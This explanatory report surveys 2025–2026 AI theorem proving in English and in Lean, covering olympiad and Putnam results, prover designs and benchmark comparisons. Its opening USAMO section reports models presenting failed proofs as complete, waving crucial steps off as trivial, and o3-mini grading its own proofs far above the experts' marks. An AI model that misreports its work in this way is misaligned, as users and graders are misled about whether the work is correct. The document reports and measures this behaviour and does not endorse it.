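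English-language models were doing no better at olympiad proofs that spring. The USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) sets six proof problems worth seven points each, as the IMO does. For *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) began testing models within hours of the 2025 problems being released, before any of them could have appeared in training data. Each model tried each problem four times. Four experts with olympiad backgrounds marked the solutions, with two working independently on each.

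Seven of the 11 models in the final version of the study scored 2 points or less out of 42. Only one of the 168 solutions those seven wrote earned full marks. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 10.3 points. Several of these models were close to the best human contestants on the AIME, so their ability to find answers was a poor guide to their ability to write proofs.

The models almost always presented their attempts as complete solutions, whereas students who can't solve an olympiad problem usually know it. The models' most common fault was bad logic, and they often called a crucial step trivial without justifying it. Some errors seem to have come from training on problems with a single final answer. On Problem 5, Alibaba's QwQ correctly worked out that every even number satisfied the condition, then gave only 2 as its answer.

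Model graders missed these faults. With a correct solution and a marking scheme to work from, OpenAI's o3-mini gave its own proofs an average of 19.5 points, compared with 0.9 from the experts.

Even so, scores rose quickly. The original DeepSeek-R1, released in January, got 2.0 points on the USAMO problems, and the late-May version got 12.6, or 30%. On the IMO problems in July, the best models scored slightly less than 40% in tests by *MathArena* (2025), a project that evaluates models on new competitions as soon as the problems come out. According to Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO*, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest among publicly available models. With the best of four attempts counted, it solved one medium-difficulty problem and came fairly close on two others. Another leading model, xAI's Grok 4, scored only 11.9%, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*.

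Unreleased models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both scored 35 out of 42, or 83%, on the IMO. The rise from under 5% on the USAMO is not a precise measurement, because the two contests had different problems and graders. But the change over those four months is much too large for differences in marking to explain.

### The 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad

Four AI systems eventually solved the first five problems of the 2025 IMO. Full marks on five problems would give a contestant 35 points, the minimum for a gold medal that year. Two of the systems wrote their proofs in English and two mainly in Lean. None solved Problem 6, on which only 6 of 630 contestants got full marks.

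| System | Form | Result | Timing | Who translated the problems | Who judged the proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's experimental model | English | Problems 1–5, 35 points | Two sessions of 4.5 hours | Nobody | Three former IMO medalists whom OpenAI hired |
| Gemini Deep Think | English | Problems 1–5, 35 points | Within the 4.5-hour limit | Nobody | IMO coordinators |
| ByteDance's Seed-Prover | Lean, with a separate geometry engine | Problems 2–5 and part of Problem 1, 30 points; the rest of Problem 1 later | Three days, and longer for Problem 1 | Human experts | The checkers; the IMO certified the 30 points |
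| Harmonic's Aristotle | Lean, with a separate geometry engine | Problems 1–5 | Announced 28 July | Harmonic | The checkers |

OpenAI announced its result first, on the Saturday after the contest. Willison quotes researcher Alexander Wei's announcement in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*. The model read the official problems and wrote its proofs without tools or internet access. The three graders had to agree on each score. OpenAI was apparently not an official entrant, so the 35 points came from its graders rather than the IMO. OpenAI published the proofs so that anyone could check them.

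Google DeepMind followed on the Monday with an official result. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, report that IMO coordinators marked Gemini's proofs by the same criteria as the students'. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, said the graders found the solutions "clear, precise and most of them easy to follow". The IMO confirmed that the proofs were complete and correct, but its review didn't cover the model or how Google DeepMind had run it, so the claim that Gemini kept to the time limit comes from the company.

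OpenAI described its model as a general reasoning system with no training specific to the IMO. Google DeepMind gave Gemini extra training on theorem proving, a collection of good solutions to other problems, and general hints about how to approach IMO questions. Both models worked on many lines of reasoning in parallel.

ByteDance entered Seed-Prover, a model that writes and repairs whole Lean proofs, at the IMO's invitation. *Seed-Prover* (2025), the team's technical report, says that human experts wrote the formal statements and that another language model proposed the answers to "find the value" problems beforehand. ByteDance's geometry engine solved Problem 2 in two seconds after the problem was translated. Seed-Prover proved Problems 3, 4 and 5 in Lean by the 18 July deadline but finished Problem 1 too late. ByteDance Seed (2025) gives the certified marks for the six problems as 2, 7,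 7, 7, 7 and 0, the equivalent of a silver medal.

Seed-Prover received two points for Problem 1, whereas AlphaProof's failed searches in 2024 had produced nothing that could earn partial credit. Seed-Prover breaks a problem into lemmas that Lean checks separately, so an unfinished attempt can still contain proved results. The markers may have given the points for some of these lemmas.

Harmonic, an American start-up, solved the same five problems with Aristotle, which plans in English and searches for the proof in Lean. According to *Aristotle* (2025), people translated the problem statements into Lean, and a language model with programming tools suggested an answer when a problem required one. Harmonic counted a problem as solved only when a checker had accepted a complete proof. It called the result "gold-medal-equivalent", which is a fair description of five complete solutions. However,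 the score of 35 points is inferred from the checked proofs and was not awarded by the IMO.

Problem 1 illustrates the difficulty of working in Lean. It concerns sets of lines that together cover a triangular grid of points, and how many of the lines can be "sunny", meaning not parallel to any side of the triangle. A typical human proof uses the fact that a line can cross at most two sides of a triangle. This is obvious from a picture and takes half a sentence in English, but it is cumbersome to state and prove in Lean. Aristotle avoided it with a more algebraic argument about permutations that leave nothing in its original place.

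### How far ahead English was

The English-language models had a small lead in problems solved. They solved five, while Seed-Prover solved four by its deadline and a fifth with more time. The other measure of the gap is the resources needed to reach the same score. English-language models appear to need far fewer, but nobody can calculate the ratio because the companies reported hours, and a system can finish sooner by running on more machines. OpenAI's Noam Brown confirmed that the team had scaled up parallel computing for the contest but declined to give much detail.

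The English-language models also started from the problems as the contestants saw them, found the answers themselves, and handled geometry in the same way as everything else. Both Lean entries needed people to write the formal statements, an informal model to propose answers, and a separate program for geometry because Lean had too little support for it. But Lean could check their proofs without a human marker, provided the formal statements were correct.

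Epoch AI was cautious about how much progress the English-language results showed, and argued that they didn't establish that language models had caught up with AlphaProof. One reason is that the five problems the models solved weren't especially hard by IMO standards. Public models could already solve or nearly solve some of them, and the unreleased models failed on the hardest problem, while AlphaProof had solved a very hard one in 2024. But AlphaProof had needed days of computing and had relied on people to translate the problems, so the 2025 models were clearly ahead in speed and independence.

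The Lean systems soon narrowed the gap in speed. In December, ByteDance Seed's *Seed Prover 1.5* (2025) reported Lean proofs of the same five problems in 16.5 hours, compared with nine hours for the two contest sessions. The problems had been public for five months by then, so this is weaker evidence than a result from the contest itself.

### Why OpenAI turned down the Lean contest

About two months before the IMO, the organisers emailed OpenAI about taking part in a formal version of the contest, in Lean. Brown said OpenAI declined because it was working on general reasoning in natural language "without the constraints of Lean", and that nobody had offered it an English-language option. His statement appears in Willison's post on the Gemini result, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*.

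The team gave a fuller account in a podcast interview, Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*. Reinforcement learning had worked best on tasks whose results a program could check, such as writing code or finding a numerical answer. OpenAI wanted methods for tasks that are hard to verify, and olympiad proofs were a good test because they are pages long and take experts a long time to mark. Using Lean would have made the proofs easy to check, removing the difficulty the team wanted to study. Wei also said that informal reasoning applies to far more of the world than anyone could formalise.

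When the interviewer asked whether the result meant that informal verification at scale could match or surpass formal verification, Brown said that was not the right lesson. Mathematicians find Lean useful, and Brown expected a general model to work better with a formal system than alone. OpenAI's decision to stay with English is not evidence that its model would have scored lower in Lean, since the team had other reasons for the choice and published no Lean result for comparison.

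Google DeepMind also used only natural language at the 2025 IMO, a year after its formal systems won silver. But Luong and Lockhart said the company was still developing AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry, and they expected the most useful systems to combine fluent English with formal verification.

### Confident errors and missing definitions

In his October 2025 essay *Formal or not formal?*, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London and a prominent advocate of Lean, compared the weaknesses of the two approaches. Language models that write in English can assert false steps with complete confidence. Lean provers are limited because much of modern mathematics uses definitions that nobody has yet written in Lean.

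One of Aristotle's English drafts for IMO Problem 4 contained a confident error. It stated that a sequence of positive integers becomes strictly decreasing and must therefore end up constant, but a strictly decreasing sequence is never constant. The draft mixed up three meanings of "decreasing", yet its main idea was sound, and Aristotle repaired the argument while translating it into Lean. Without the formal step, a reader would have had to notice the mistake.

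Some results in 2025 suggested that developers could reduce such errors without Lean. OpenAI's model gave "no answer" on Problem 6 after a long attempt, where the models in the USAMO study would nearly always have presented a false proof. In November DeepSeek released DeepSeekMath-V2, which learned to look for faults in its own English proofs. Better models made fewer false steps, but the remaining ones were harder to spot. In the 2026 study by Gonzalez and colleagues, experts rejected nearly a quarter of GPT-5 Pro's proofs, often over a single gap.

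The worry about definitions was also well founded in 2025. *Seed-Prover* reports that the system proved about half of PutnamBench but only 30 of the 100 problems in CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems that often introduce concepts of their own. It did much better when it was given the definitions, proving 81.8% of miniCTX-v2, a test that uses theorems from recent Lean projects together with the surrounding definitions.

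Aristotle could also handle unfamiliar definitions. Harmonic ran it on several chapters of a Lean version of Terence Tao's analysis textbook, which builds its own integers and sets instead of using Mathlib's. It gave counterexamples to four exercises that were false as written and proved all the others it received. For IMO problems, it also introduced small definitions that the question hadn't suggested, such as a particular set of primes in Problem 3. These were much simpler than the many layers of definitions that a research topic may need.

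Later developments eased this worry more than the one about confident errors. By late 2026, AI systems could write many of the missing definitions, so a gap in Mathlib more often added work than prevented a proof. This also created a new source of error, because a prover that gets a definition slightly wrong can produce a valid proof about the wrong object.

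## Provers that plan in English and write in Lean, late 2025

The English-language models that moved ahead in July 2025 also gave developers a way to improve Lean provers. *Hilbert* (Varambally, Voice et al., 2025) reports that, as of that September, human markers had found that general language models could prove a little over 80% of PutnamBench's university competition problems in English, while the best publicly available Lean prover had managed 13%. General models could plan a proof but rarely got through a long Lean file without an error. Specialised provers wrote good short Lean proofs but were bad at using existing theorems and correcting their own mistakes. Several teams built systems that combined the two skills, and by the end of the year the best of them had proved more than 85% of PutnamBench.

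### From an English plan to a checked proof

Take the claim that n³ − n is divisible by 6 for every integer n. An informal proof factorises the expression as (n − 1)n(n + 1) and observes that any three consecutive integers include an even number and a multiple of 3. A language model can turn this plan into a Lean sketch:

```lean
theorem six_divides (n : ℤ) : 6 ∣ n^3 - n := by
  have h2 : 2 ∣ n^3 - n := by sorry
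  have h3 : 3 ∣ n^3 - n := by sorry
  omega
```

Each `have` line states a lemma, with `sorry` in place of its proof. The last line uses `omega`, a tactic for integer arithmetic, to derive the theorem from the two lemmas. Once Lean accepts the sketch, only the lemmas still need proofs, and a prover can work on them separately.

Suppose it proves `h2` but fails on `h3`. Lean's error message may point to a misspelt theorem name or a case that the proof left out, and the model can revise its attempt. If revision doesn't help, the system can treat `h3` as a new theorem and split it into three cases, one for each remainder that n can leave on division by 3. The full procedure is:

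1. Write an informal proof.
2. Break it into lemmas.
3. State the lemmas in Lean and check that the theorem follows from them.
4. Try to prove each lemma.
5. Read the checker's errors and revise.
6. If a lemma still resists, start again from step 1 with that lemma as the theorem.

Draft, Sketch, and Prove used the early steps in 2022, but it split each theorem only once, so a proof attempt failed if any gap was too large for its automated provers.

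### How the systems differ

Hilbert, from researchers at Apple and the University of California, San Diego, first gives a specialised prover four attempts at the whole theorem, since an easy theorem needs no plan. If all four fail, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro plans the proof. It searches Mathlib for useful theorems, writes an informal proof with those theorems as context, and converts that proof into a Lean sketch.

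After drafting a proof, Harmonic's Aristotle adds a stage in English, in which its model rewrites the argument as a series of lemmas that each need only a very short proof. It then states the lemmas in Lean. Harmonic ran many copies of this process in parallel at the 2025 IMO, which produced many different plans for each problem.

ByteDance's first Seed-Prover could start without a plan. In its most compute-intensive setting, a model proposed about 5,000 conjectures about the problem, for example that an unknown function never takes the same value twice. The prover tried to prove or disprove each one. After several days it had proved thousands of facts, and it used a few hundred of the most promising to try to prove the theorem itself. According to *Seed-Prover*, the facts that were hardest to prove were often the crucial ones. This method can work on problems that the model cannot solve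 in English, but it uses a lot of computing time on facts that turn out to be irrelevant.

By December ByteDance had moved closer to Hilbert's design. Seed-Prover 1.5 uses one model to write English proofs, another to turn them into Lean sketches and a third to prove the lemmas. ByteDance Seed trained the sketching model by reinforcement learning, rewarding a sketch only if Lean accepted it, it had at least three lemmas, and a language model judged the lemmas to be true and the split to be useful. The language model has to judge whether the lemmas are true because Lean checks only that the theorem follows from them. Lean will therefore accept a sketch that can't be completed because one of its lemmas is false.

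The systems also prove lemmas differently. Hilbert gives each lemma to the specialised prover first, because running it takes little compute and a valid proof shows that the lemma is true. If four attempts fail, Gemini checks the lemma for errors such as a missing hypothesis, then tries to write a short Lean proof itself. It abandons a faulty proof longer than 30 lines, because the length suggests that the lemma needs splitting. Hilbert can split lemmas into smaller lemmas up to five levels deep.

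Aristotle builds each proof one tactic at a time with a tree search, as AlphaProof did. The model can reason in English before each tactic and leave comments in the code to use later. The search also tries to disprove each goal so that it can abandon false ones. After a failed round, the model receives the list of lemmas with the proved ones marked, keeps those, and proposes new ones to fill the gaps. For hard problems, Harmonic also retrains the model between rounds on records of the model's own searches.

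Seed-Prover 1.5 submits one lemma at a time to Lean and stores each proved lemma so it doesn't have to prove it again. It can also search Mathlib and run Python. If it disproves a lemma, it repairs the sketch. If it can neither prove nor disprove the lemma, it writes a new English proof of it and splits it further.

### What the ablations show

On miniF2F, Hilbert's specialised prover solved 75% of the problems with four attempts at each and no splitting into subproblems. The full system solved 98.4% with two levels of splitting and 98.7% with three. Splitting also used far more computation, but that alone doesn't explain the gain, because the same prover reached only 92.2% with 8,192 attempts at whole proofs.

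In Hilbert, the general model mattered more than the specialised prover. When Varambally and colleagues swapped the prover for a much smaller one, Hilbert's miniF2F score fell only from 99.2% to 98.4%. When they replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the PutnamBench score fell from 462 problems out of 660 to 88. The specialised prover alone had already solved 86 of 644, so the rest of the system added almost nothing with the weaker general model. Gemini also wrote the Lean sketches and some of the lemma proofs, so the drop may reflect gpt-oss-120b's weaker Lean as well as its weaker planning.

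Searching Mathlib raised Hilbert's miniF2F score by only 1.3 points, but on problems that needed splitting, it cut the general model's output from 4.0 million tokens to 2.3 million. Without the search, the model wasted tokens on proofs that cited theorems by the wrong names.

The evidence from ByteDance is harder to interpret. The Lean-writing part of Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 359 of 660 PutnamBench problems on its own, and the complete system solved 580, but the complete system probably used much more computation. *Seed-Prover* gives one example of the benefit of revising after errors. Its system proved Problem 2 of the 2022 IMO with a budget equivalent to at most 256 whole proofs when it could revise, but needed 8,192 when it could not.

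Kung, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LEAP*, tested revision on 30 of the easier problems in a set of olympiad questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 6 of them in Lean with 128 separate attempts, and 11 with a single attempt that it could revise up to 20 times. Goedel-Prover-V2, the larger of Hilbert's two specialised provers, solved 3 with separate attempts and 2 with revision. The sample is small, but the result fits the idea that error messages help only a model that can interpret them. Their system, LEAP, also lets different plans for the same theorem share lemmas, which raised its score from 22 to 25 on the easier problems and from 12 to 17 on 30 harder ones.

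### The arithmetic of checked retries

Splitting works well with a checker because the prover can retry one lemma without touching the others. If a proof needs m lemmas, each attempt at a lemma succeeds with probability p, and the prover gets k independent attempts at each, the chance of completing the proof is

(1 − (1 − p)ᵏ)ᵐ

The inner part, (1 − p)ᵏ, is the chance that all k attempts at a lemma fail. For 20 lemmas and p = 0.9, the formula gives:

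| Attempts per lemma | Chance of proving one lemma | Chance of proving all 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 12% |
| 2 | 99% | 82% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 98% |
| 4 | 99.99% | 99.8% |

Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026) reports that the company's prover's proofs on PutnamBench contain an average of about 18 lemmas and theorems.

The retries add little work because the system proves most lemmas on the first attempt. Twenty lemmas take about 22 attempts on average. A system that had to rewrite the entire proof after any mistake would need about eight attempts at the full proof on average, or about 160 lemma proofs, and would have only a 40% chance of succeeding within four attempts.

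An English-language system can split and retry in the same way, but it relies on a judge to determine when a proof is correct. Suppose the judge accepts 38% of faulty proofs, as GPT-5.2 Pro did in the study by Gonzalez and colleagues, and never rejects a correct one. The chance that an accepted lemma proof is correct is then 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.38), or about 96%, and the chance that all 20 are correct is 44%. More retries don't help, because the remaining errors are in proofs the judge has already accepted. A judge would probably do better on short lemmas than on the full university-level proofs in that study, but it would have to be extremely accurate to match the kernel.

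The figure of 99.8% depends on the attempts being independent, and often they aren't. In the worst case, the prover always succeeds on 90% of lemmas and always fails on the other 10%. Retries then achieve nothing, and the chance of completing the proof stays at 12%. Even if only 2% of lemmas are false or beyond the prover's ability, the chance of completing a 20-lemma proof cannot exceed 67%. Real provers show this pattern. In the *FormalMATH* tests, a hundredfold increase in attempts raised STP's score by less than five points.

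A bad plan can also make every retry fail in the same way. Kung and colleagues describe such a case on Problem A5 of the 2025 Putnam competition. LEAP split a goal into a lemma by expanding some definitions, then split that lemma by folding the definitions back up, which produced the original goal again. Lean accepted both steps because each was logically valid. LEAP normally has a language model review each split and reject those that make no progress. LEAP proved A5 in two runs with the reviewer but failed in all eight runs without it.

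The systems therefore do more than retry. They also check whether a lemma is false, split it again and rewrite the plan. Each of these steps changes the problem the prover faces, so the next attempt is more likely to avoid the same failure.

### PutnamBench, from one problem to all 672

Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin translated past Putnam problems by hand to make *PutnamBench*, which now has 672 problems in Lean. In July 2024, it had 640 Lean problems, and the methods the team had tested could solve only one of them.

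Aleph, a prover that Logical Intelligence designed for verifying software, set several of the later records. *Aleph prover* (Logical Intelligence, 2025) reports the first of them. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (Lwin, 2026) reports the most recent full score. Lwin used Anthropic's general model Claude Opus 5 with a set of Lean tools and a second session to review each proof. In the table, an H20-day means one Nvidia H20 chip running for a day.

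| Date | System | Solved | Budget or cost per problem | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Goedel-Prover-V2 | 86 of 644 | 184 attempts | Varambally and colleagues |
| July 2025 | Seed-Prover | 331 of 657 | 18 H20-days | ByteDance Seed |
| September 2025 | Hilbert | 462 of 660 | Average of 1,840 attempts | ByteDance Seed |
| 30 November 2025 | Aleph | 500 of 660 | $23 per solved problem | Logical Intelligence |
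| December 2025 | Seed-Prover 1.5 | 580 of 660 | 10 H20-days | ByteDance Seed |
| 22 December 2025 | Aleph | 637 of 672 | $54 per solved problem | Logical Intelligence |
| 6 January 2026 | Aleph | 668 of 672 | $68 per solved problem | Logical Intelligence |
| 25 August 2026 | Aleph | 672 of 672 | $74 | Logical Intelligence |
| October 2026 | Claude Opus 5 with Lwin's tools | 672 of 672 | $4.72 | Lwin |

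AlphaProof, which searched for proofs without an English plan, solved 56% with about 500 days of computing per problem on Google's TPU chips. Seed-Prover 1.5 solved far more problems with far fewer chip-days, though chip-days on different hardware aren't directly comparable. *Beyond the Library* (2026) puts Seed-Prover 1.5's budget at roughly $168 per problem at cloud prices.

Aleph's average cost rose as it solved harder problems. The December figures imply that the 137 problems it solved after November cost about $170 each, compared with $23 each for the first 500. Lwin's much lower cost is probably due largely to newer models, since Aleph's January score relied on OpenAI's older GPT-5.2.

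By December 2025, Lean provers had scored above the 80-odd per cent that general models had achieved in English. This doesn't show that proving in Lean had overtaken proving in English, since the English figure came from models at least several months older, and human markers could hardly have graded thousands of attempts per problem.

The Lean scores also measure a slightly easier task than students face, because the usual version of the benchmark supplies the answer to the roughly 60% of problems that ask for one. *Discover and Prove* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) withheld those answers, and its system, which paired gpt-oss-120b with Goedel-Prover-V2, proved only 19 of these problems. Language models got over 80% of the answers right in English, so writing the Lean proof was much harder than finding the answer. Newer provers have overcome most of that difficulty.

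Some of the benchmark's formal statements were also wrong. During its full run, Aleph could compare the English problems with the Lean versions, and it proposed corrections to 28 of the Lean versions, about 4% of the total. PutnamBench's maintainers accepted all 28.

The number of PutnamBench problems solved no longer distinguishes the best systems. The benchmark is also a weak test of new reasoning, because most of its problems are old and have published English solutions that may be in a model's training data. Lwin prevented the system from accessing reference solutions during the run but makes no claim about the training data. A newly written exam avoids this risk.

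### The 2025 Putnam competition

The 2025 exam took place on 6 December, with twelve problems worth ten points each in two three-hour sessions. The top student scored 110 and the median score was 2. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) reports that an official proctor sent the company each half of the exam after its session had begun. Axiom's Lean system, AxiomProver, solved eight problems before the exam ended and the other four (A5, A6, B4 and B6) in the following days. Eight solutions are worth at most 80 points, so AxiomProver fell short of the top student's score within the time limit.

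Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* lists 354 minutes of proving for problem B5 but counts it as solved during a three-hour session, which leaves some doubt about the timing. The figure may be the total for work that ran in parallel, or it may come from a later run.

Other Lean systems attempted the same exam, the 2025 Putnam. In January 2026, Liu's *Numina-Lean-Agent solves 12 problems on Putnam2025* announced proofs of all 12 problems from an agent that used only general models (Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.2). *MerLean-Prover* (2026) later reported the same score with Claude Opus 4.7. Kung and colleagues ran LEAP and several rival systems themselves.

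| System | Solved | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| AxiomProver | 12 | 8 during the exam, 4 in the following days |
| Numina-Lean-Agent | 12 | Announced 20 January 2026 |
| LEAP | 12 | Two runs |
| MerLean-Prover | 12 | Reported in May 2026 |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | 11 | Within nine hours, up to 40 H20-days per problem |
| Aristotle | 9 | Two runs; *MerLean-Prover* gives 10 |
| Hilbert | 4 | Two runs of up to seven days each |
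| Gemini 3.1 Pro, writing whole proofs | 0 | 128 attempts |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, writing whole proofs | 0 | 128 attempts |

LEAP solved every problem using Gemini 3.1 Pro, which solved none when it wrote whole proofs in one go. This is strong evidence that planning, splitting up problems and revising made the difference, although LEAP could also use much more computation on each problem.

Hilbert's score is surprisingly low for a system that had solved 70% of PutnamBench, especially since Kung and colleagues gave it a newer Gemini model. If it had a 70% chance on each problem, it would solve four or fewer about 1% of the time. The 2025 problems may be harder than the average of the past six decades, or Hilbert may have done better on the older ones because its general model had been trained on their solutions.

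Only AxiomProver's first eight solutions were produced under exam conditions. Joseph Myers, who had helped to mark AlphaProof's IMO solutions, asked whether people had adjusted Numina-Lean-Agent's settings after seeing its earlier attempts, which would make the result closer to a collaboration. Liu replied that the agent had divided up A5 on its own and that the budgets in the team's paper were totals calculated afterwards, but didn't say how many runs the team had made.

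These results don't provide a direct comparison with English. For that, ByteDance Seed uses the 2024 Putnam exam, on which DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored nearly full marks with English proofs. But the two exams contain different problems, and the 2024 problems had been public for almost a year when DeepSeek released the model. The 2025 results show that Lean provers could complete a new Putnam exam, which rules out a large gap in problems solved at this level when the provers have a few days.

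Writing a proof in Lean can require much more text than explaining it informally. Problem A5 asks which patterns of rises and falls occur in the most orderings of the numbers 1 to n. Axiom's mathematicians and AxiomProver both had the idea of cutting each ordering at its largest or smallest number and counting the two pieces separately. People can explain this in a couple of paragraphs, but the Lean proof is 2,054 lines long. A5 was also the only problem that Seed-Prover 1.5 failed to solve.

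### A ring of 2025 matrices

AxiomProver approached Problem A4 differently from the company's mathematicians. The task is to find the smallest n for which 2025 matrices of size n × n can be arranged in a ring so that each commutes with its two neighbours and no others. Two matrices A and B commute if AB = BA.

Two-by-two matrices are too small. If two of them commute with a third, they commute with each other, unless the third is a multiple of the identity matrix, which commutes with everything. The two neighbours of any matrix in the ring would therefore have to commute, which the problem forbids.

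Axiom's mathematicians looked for an algebraic construction. One of them suspected that the answer was 3, and they found three-by-three examples for rings of up to ten matrices, but they had no method that worked for 2025 matrices.

AxiomProver turned the problem into geometry. It chose a unit vector v for each matrix and let the matrix be P = vvᵀ, which projects every point in three-dimensional space onto the line through v. For two unit vectors u and v, the products of their projections are

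(uuᵀ)(vvᵀ) = (u·v) uvᵀ and (vvᵀ)(uuᵀ) = (u·v) vuᵀ

where u·v is the dot product, which is zero when the vectors are perpendicular. The two products are therefore equal only if u and v are perpendicular or lie along the same line. It remains to find 2025 vectors in a ring, all along different lines, with each perpendicular to its two neighbours and to no others.

Many such rings exist in three dimensions. Each new vector can point in any direction perpendicular to the previous one, and the last can always be chosen perpendicular to both the one before it and the first, which closes the ring. A person would probably regard the rest as obvious, since almost any choice avoids unwanted right angles. Most of the Lean proof checks that one particular ring has the required properties.

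For B4, an inequality about a grid of whole numbers, one of Axiom's mathematicians found a proof that a single picture could explain. It matches the entries on one diagonal with entries equal to 1. AxiomProver instead worked through the rows and columns case by case, in 1,061 lines of Lean.

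## The same problems set in both forms, 2025 to 2026

In September 2025, PutnamBench scores were far higher in English than in Lean, but the English and Lean scores came from different models. Other researchers gave the same model each problem in both forms, and some of the gaps they found were even wider. Several models wrote correct English proofs for most problems and proved almost none in Lean. But most of these tests required the model to write a whole Lean proof without running any of it. By October 2026, models that could run their code and search Mathlib were proving every problem on a Lean benchmark of similar difficulty.

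### Graduate algebra and analysis

*FATE* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2025) presents two sets of 100 algebra problems. FATE-H is at the level of a graduate course, and FATE-X is at or above the level of a doctoral qualifying exam. Doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in algebra had two and a half hours for five problems. They solved 73% of the FATE-H problems they tried and 21% of the FATE-X problems they tried.

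Each model had 64 attempts to write a complete Lean proof of each formal statement, and could not run Lean or search Mathlib. Four of the models always wrote an English proof before translating it into Lean, so experts could grade the English draft from one attempt per problem.

Allowing 64 attempts in Lean and only one in English favours Lean. However, the English proofs were only drafts for the Lean task, and they probably understate what the model could do in English. DeepSeek-R1's drafts for the FATE-X problems were 33% accurate. Its accuracy rose to 43% when it received the problems in English and didn't have to write Lean, and to 39% when it also saw the formal statements. With only 100 problems, some of this difference may be due to chance.

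The experts may also have marked too harshly in places. DeepSeek-R1 claimed that an Artinian local ring is Gorenstein if its socle is one-dimensional. Jiang and colleagues list this claim as false, but it is a standard theorem, and every attempt they tested on that problem relied on it.

*MA-ProofBench* (Pu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test in mathematical analysis, the study of limits, integrals and spaces of functions. Level I has 100 undergraduate textbook exercises, and Level II has 100 problems from doctoral qualifying exams. Here the English proof was a separate task. Three open models wrote one English proof per problem. GPT-5.5 marked each proof 0, 0.5 or 1, and only a full mark counted as correct. The models had 32 attempts per problem in Lean, again without feedback.

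All four sets contain 100 problems, so the scores below are both counts and percentages. The easier sets are FATE-H and Level I.

| Benchmark | Model | English, easier set | Lean, easier set | English, harder set | Lean, harder set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FATE | DeepSeek-R1 | 71 | 0 | 33 | 0 |
| FATE | Goedel-Prover-V2 | 48 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| FATE | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 39 | 3 | 9 | 0 |
| FATE | Kimina-Prover | 35 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
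| MA-ProofBench | GLM-5.1 | 90 | 1 | 75 | 0 |
| MA-ProofBench | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 85 | 7 | 66 | 2 |
| MA-ProofBench | Qwen3-235B | 66 | 1 | 42 | 0 |

GPT-5.5 judges the English proofs in MA-ProofBench, but a lenient judge can't explain the gap. If it accepted 38% of faulty proofs, as GPT-5.2 Pro did in the study by Gonzalez and colleagues, and never rejected a correct one, GLM-5.1's true English scores would be about 84 and 60, still far above its formal scores of 1 and 0.

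A model's score in English was a poor predictor of its score in Lean. GLM-5.1 scored higher than DeepSeek-V3.2 in English at both levels but lower in Lean at both. Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano, a much smaller model whose training included many Lean proofs, proved four Level I problems in Lean, while GLM-5.1 proved one. GPT-5.5 had the highest Lean score at Level I, 16% with eight attempts, and tied with Gemini 3.1 Pro at 5% on Level II. Pu and colleagues used GPT-5.5 only as the judge in English, so the gap between its English and Lean scores is unknown.

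### GPT-5.4 in English and in Lean

Two benchmarks test GPT-5.4, a stronger model than most of those above, in both forms. According to *MathAdv*, it proved 10.6% of the Lean problems with 32 attempts at each. In English, it got 64.2% of the direct-answer questions and 82.9% of the multiple-choice questions right, but neither task requires a proof. For example, one original problem is to prove a formula for the average time a random walk takes to reach either of two boundaries. The direct-answer version requires only the formula, and the multiple-choice version requires choosing which of five theorems or concepts would help most.

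Only 81 of the 321 problems have a direct-answer version, so the two scores behind the 54-point difference also come from different sets of problems. The difference shows that GPT-5.4 had learned much of the relevant mathematics, but doesn't measure how often the model could have written a proof in English. The specialised prover Goedel-Prover-SFT, by contrast, did better in Lean. It proved 10.6% of the problems there and got only 4.9% of the direct answers right, probably because it was trained so heavily on Lean.

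*QuantumLean-Bench* pairs English and Lean versions of 932 problems in quantum physics, computing, chemistry and related subjects. GPT-5.4's strict accuracy was 96.1% in English and 36.1% in Lean. Answers receive 0, 1 or 2 marks, and GPT-5.4 averaged 62.1% of the maximum in Lean. If strict accuracy counts only full marks, about half its Lean answers received 1 mark. Lean's kernel either accepts a proof or rejects it, so the 60-point difference in strict accuracy is the better estimate of the performance gap, though it depends on what the rubric required for full marks.

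### Single steps and whole exercises

Models do much better when they have to prove only one step. *ProofGap* (Xie, Hui and colleagues, 2026) split textbook solutions to 3,015 analysis exercises into 26,116 steps and translated each step into a Lean theorem that assumes the conclusions of earlier steps. The model therefore doesn't need to plan the solution or prove the earlier steps.

The strongest models were tested on 280 of these steps and on the 280 complete exercises the steps came from, with a limit of 8,192 tokens per attempt.

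| Model | Steps, one attempt | Exercises, one attempt | Steps, eight attempts | Exercises, eight attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.3% | 13.0% | 87.9% | 21.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77.5% | 8.2% | 87.9% | 13.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 70.7% | 7.1% | 81.1% | 8.9% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 (small version) | 29.7% | 4.0% | 39.3% | 7.1% |

An exercise has 8.66 steps on average. If GPT-5.6 Sol had a 79.3% chance of completing each step, independent of the others, it would complete about 0.793^8.66, or 13%, of the exercises. This matches its actual score with one attempt. The same calculation gives 11% for Claude Opus 4.8, slightly more than its actual score.

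The match is partly luck, because exercises vary in length and a model working on a whole exercise has to find the intermediate conclusions itself. The formula predicts that Goedel-Prover-V2 would complete almost no exercises, but the model proved 4%, presumably because its successes were concentrated in the easy ones. For the stronger models, though, small failure rates at each step could account for much of the loss.

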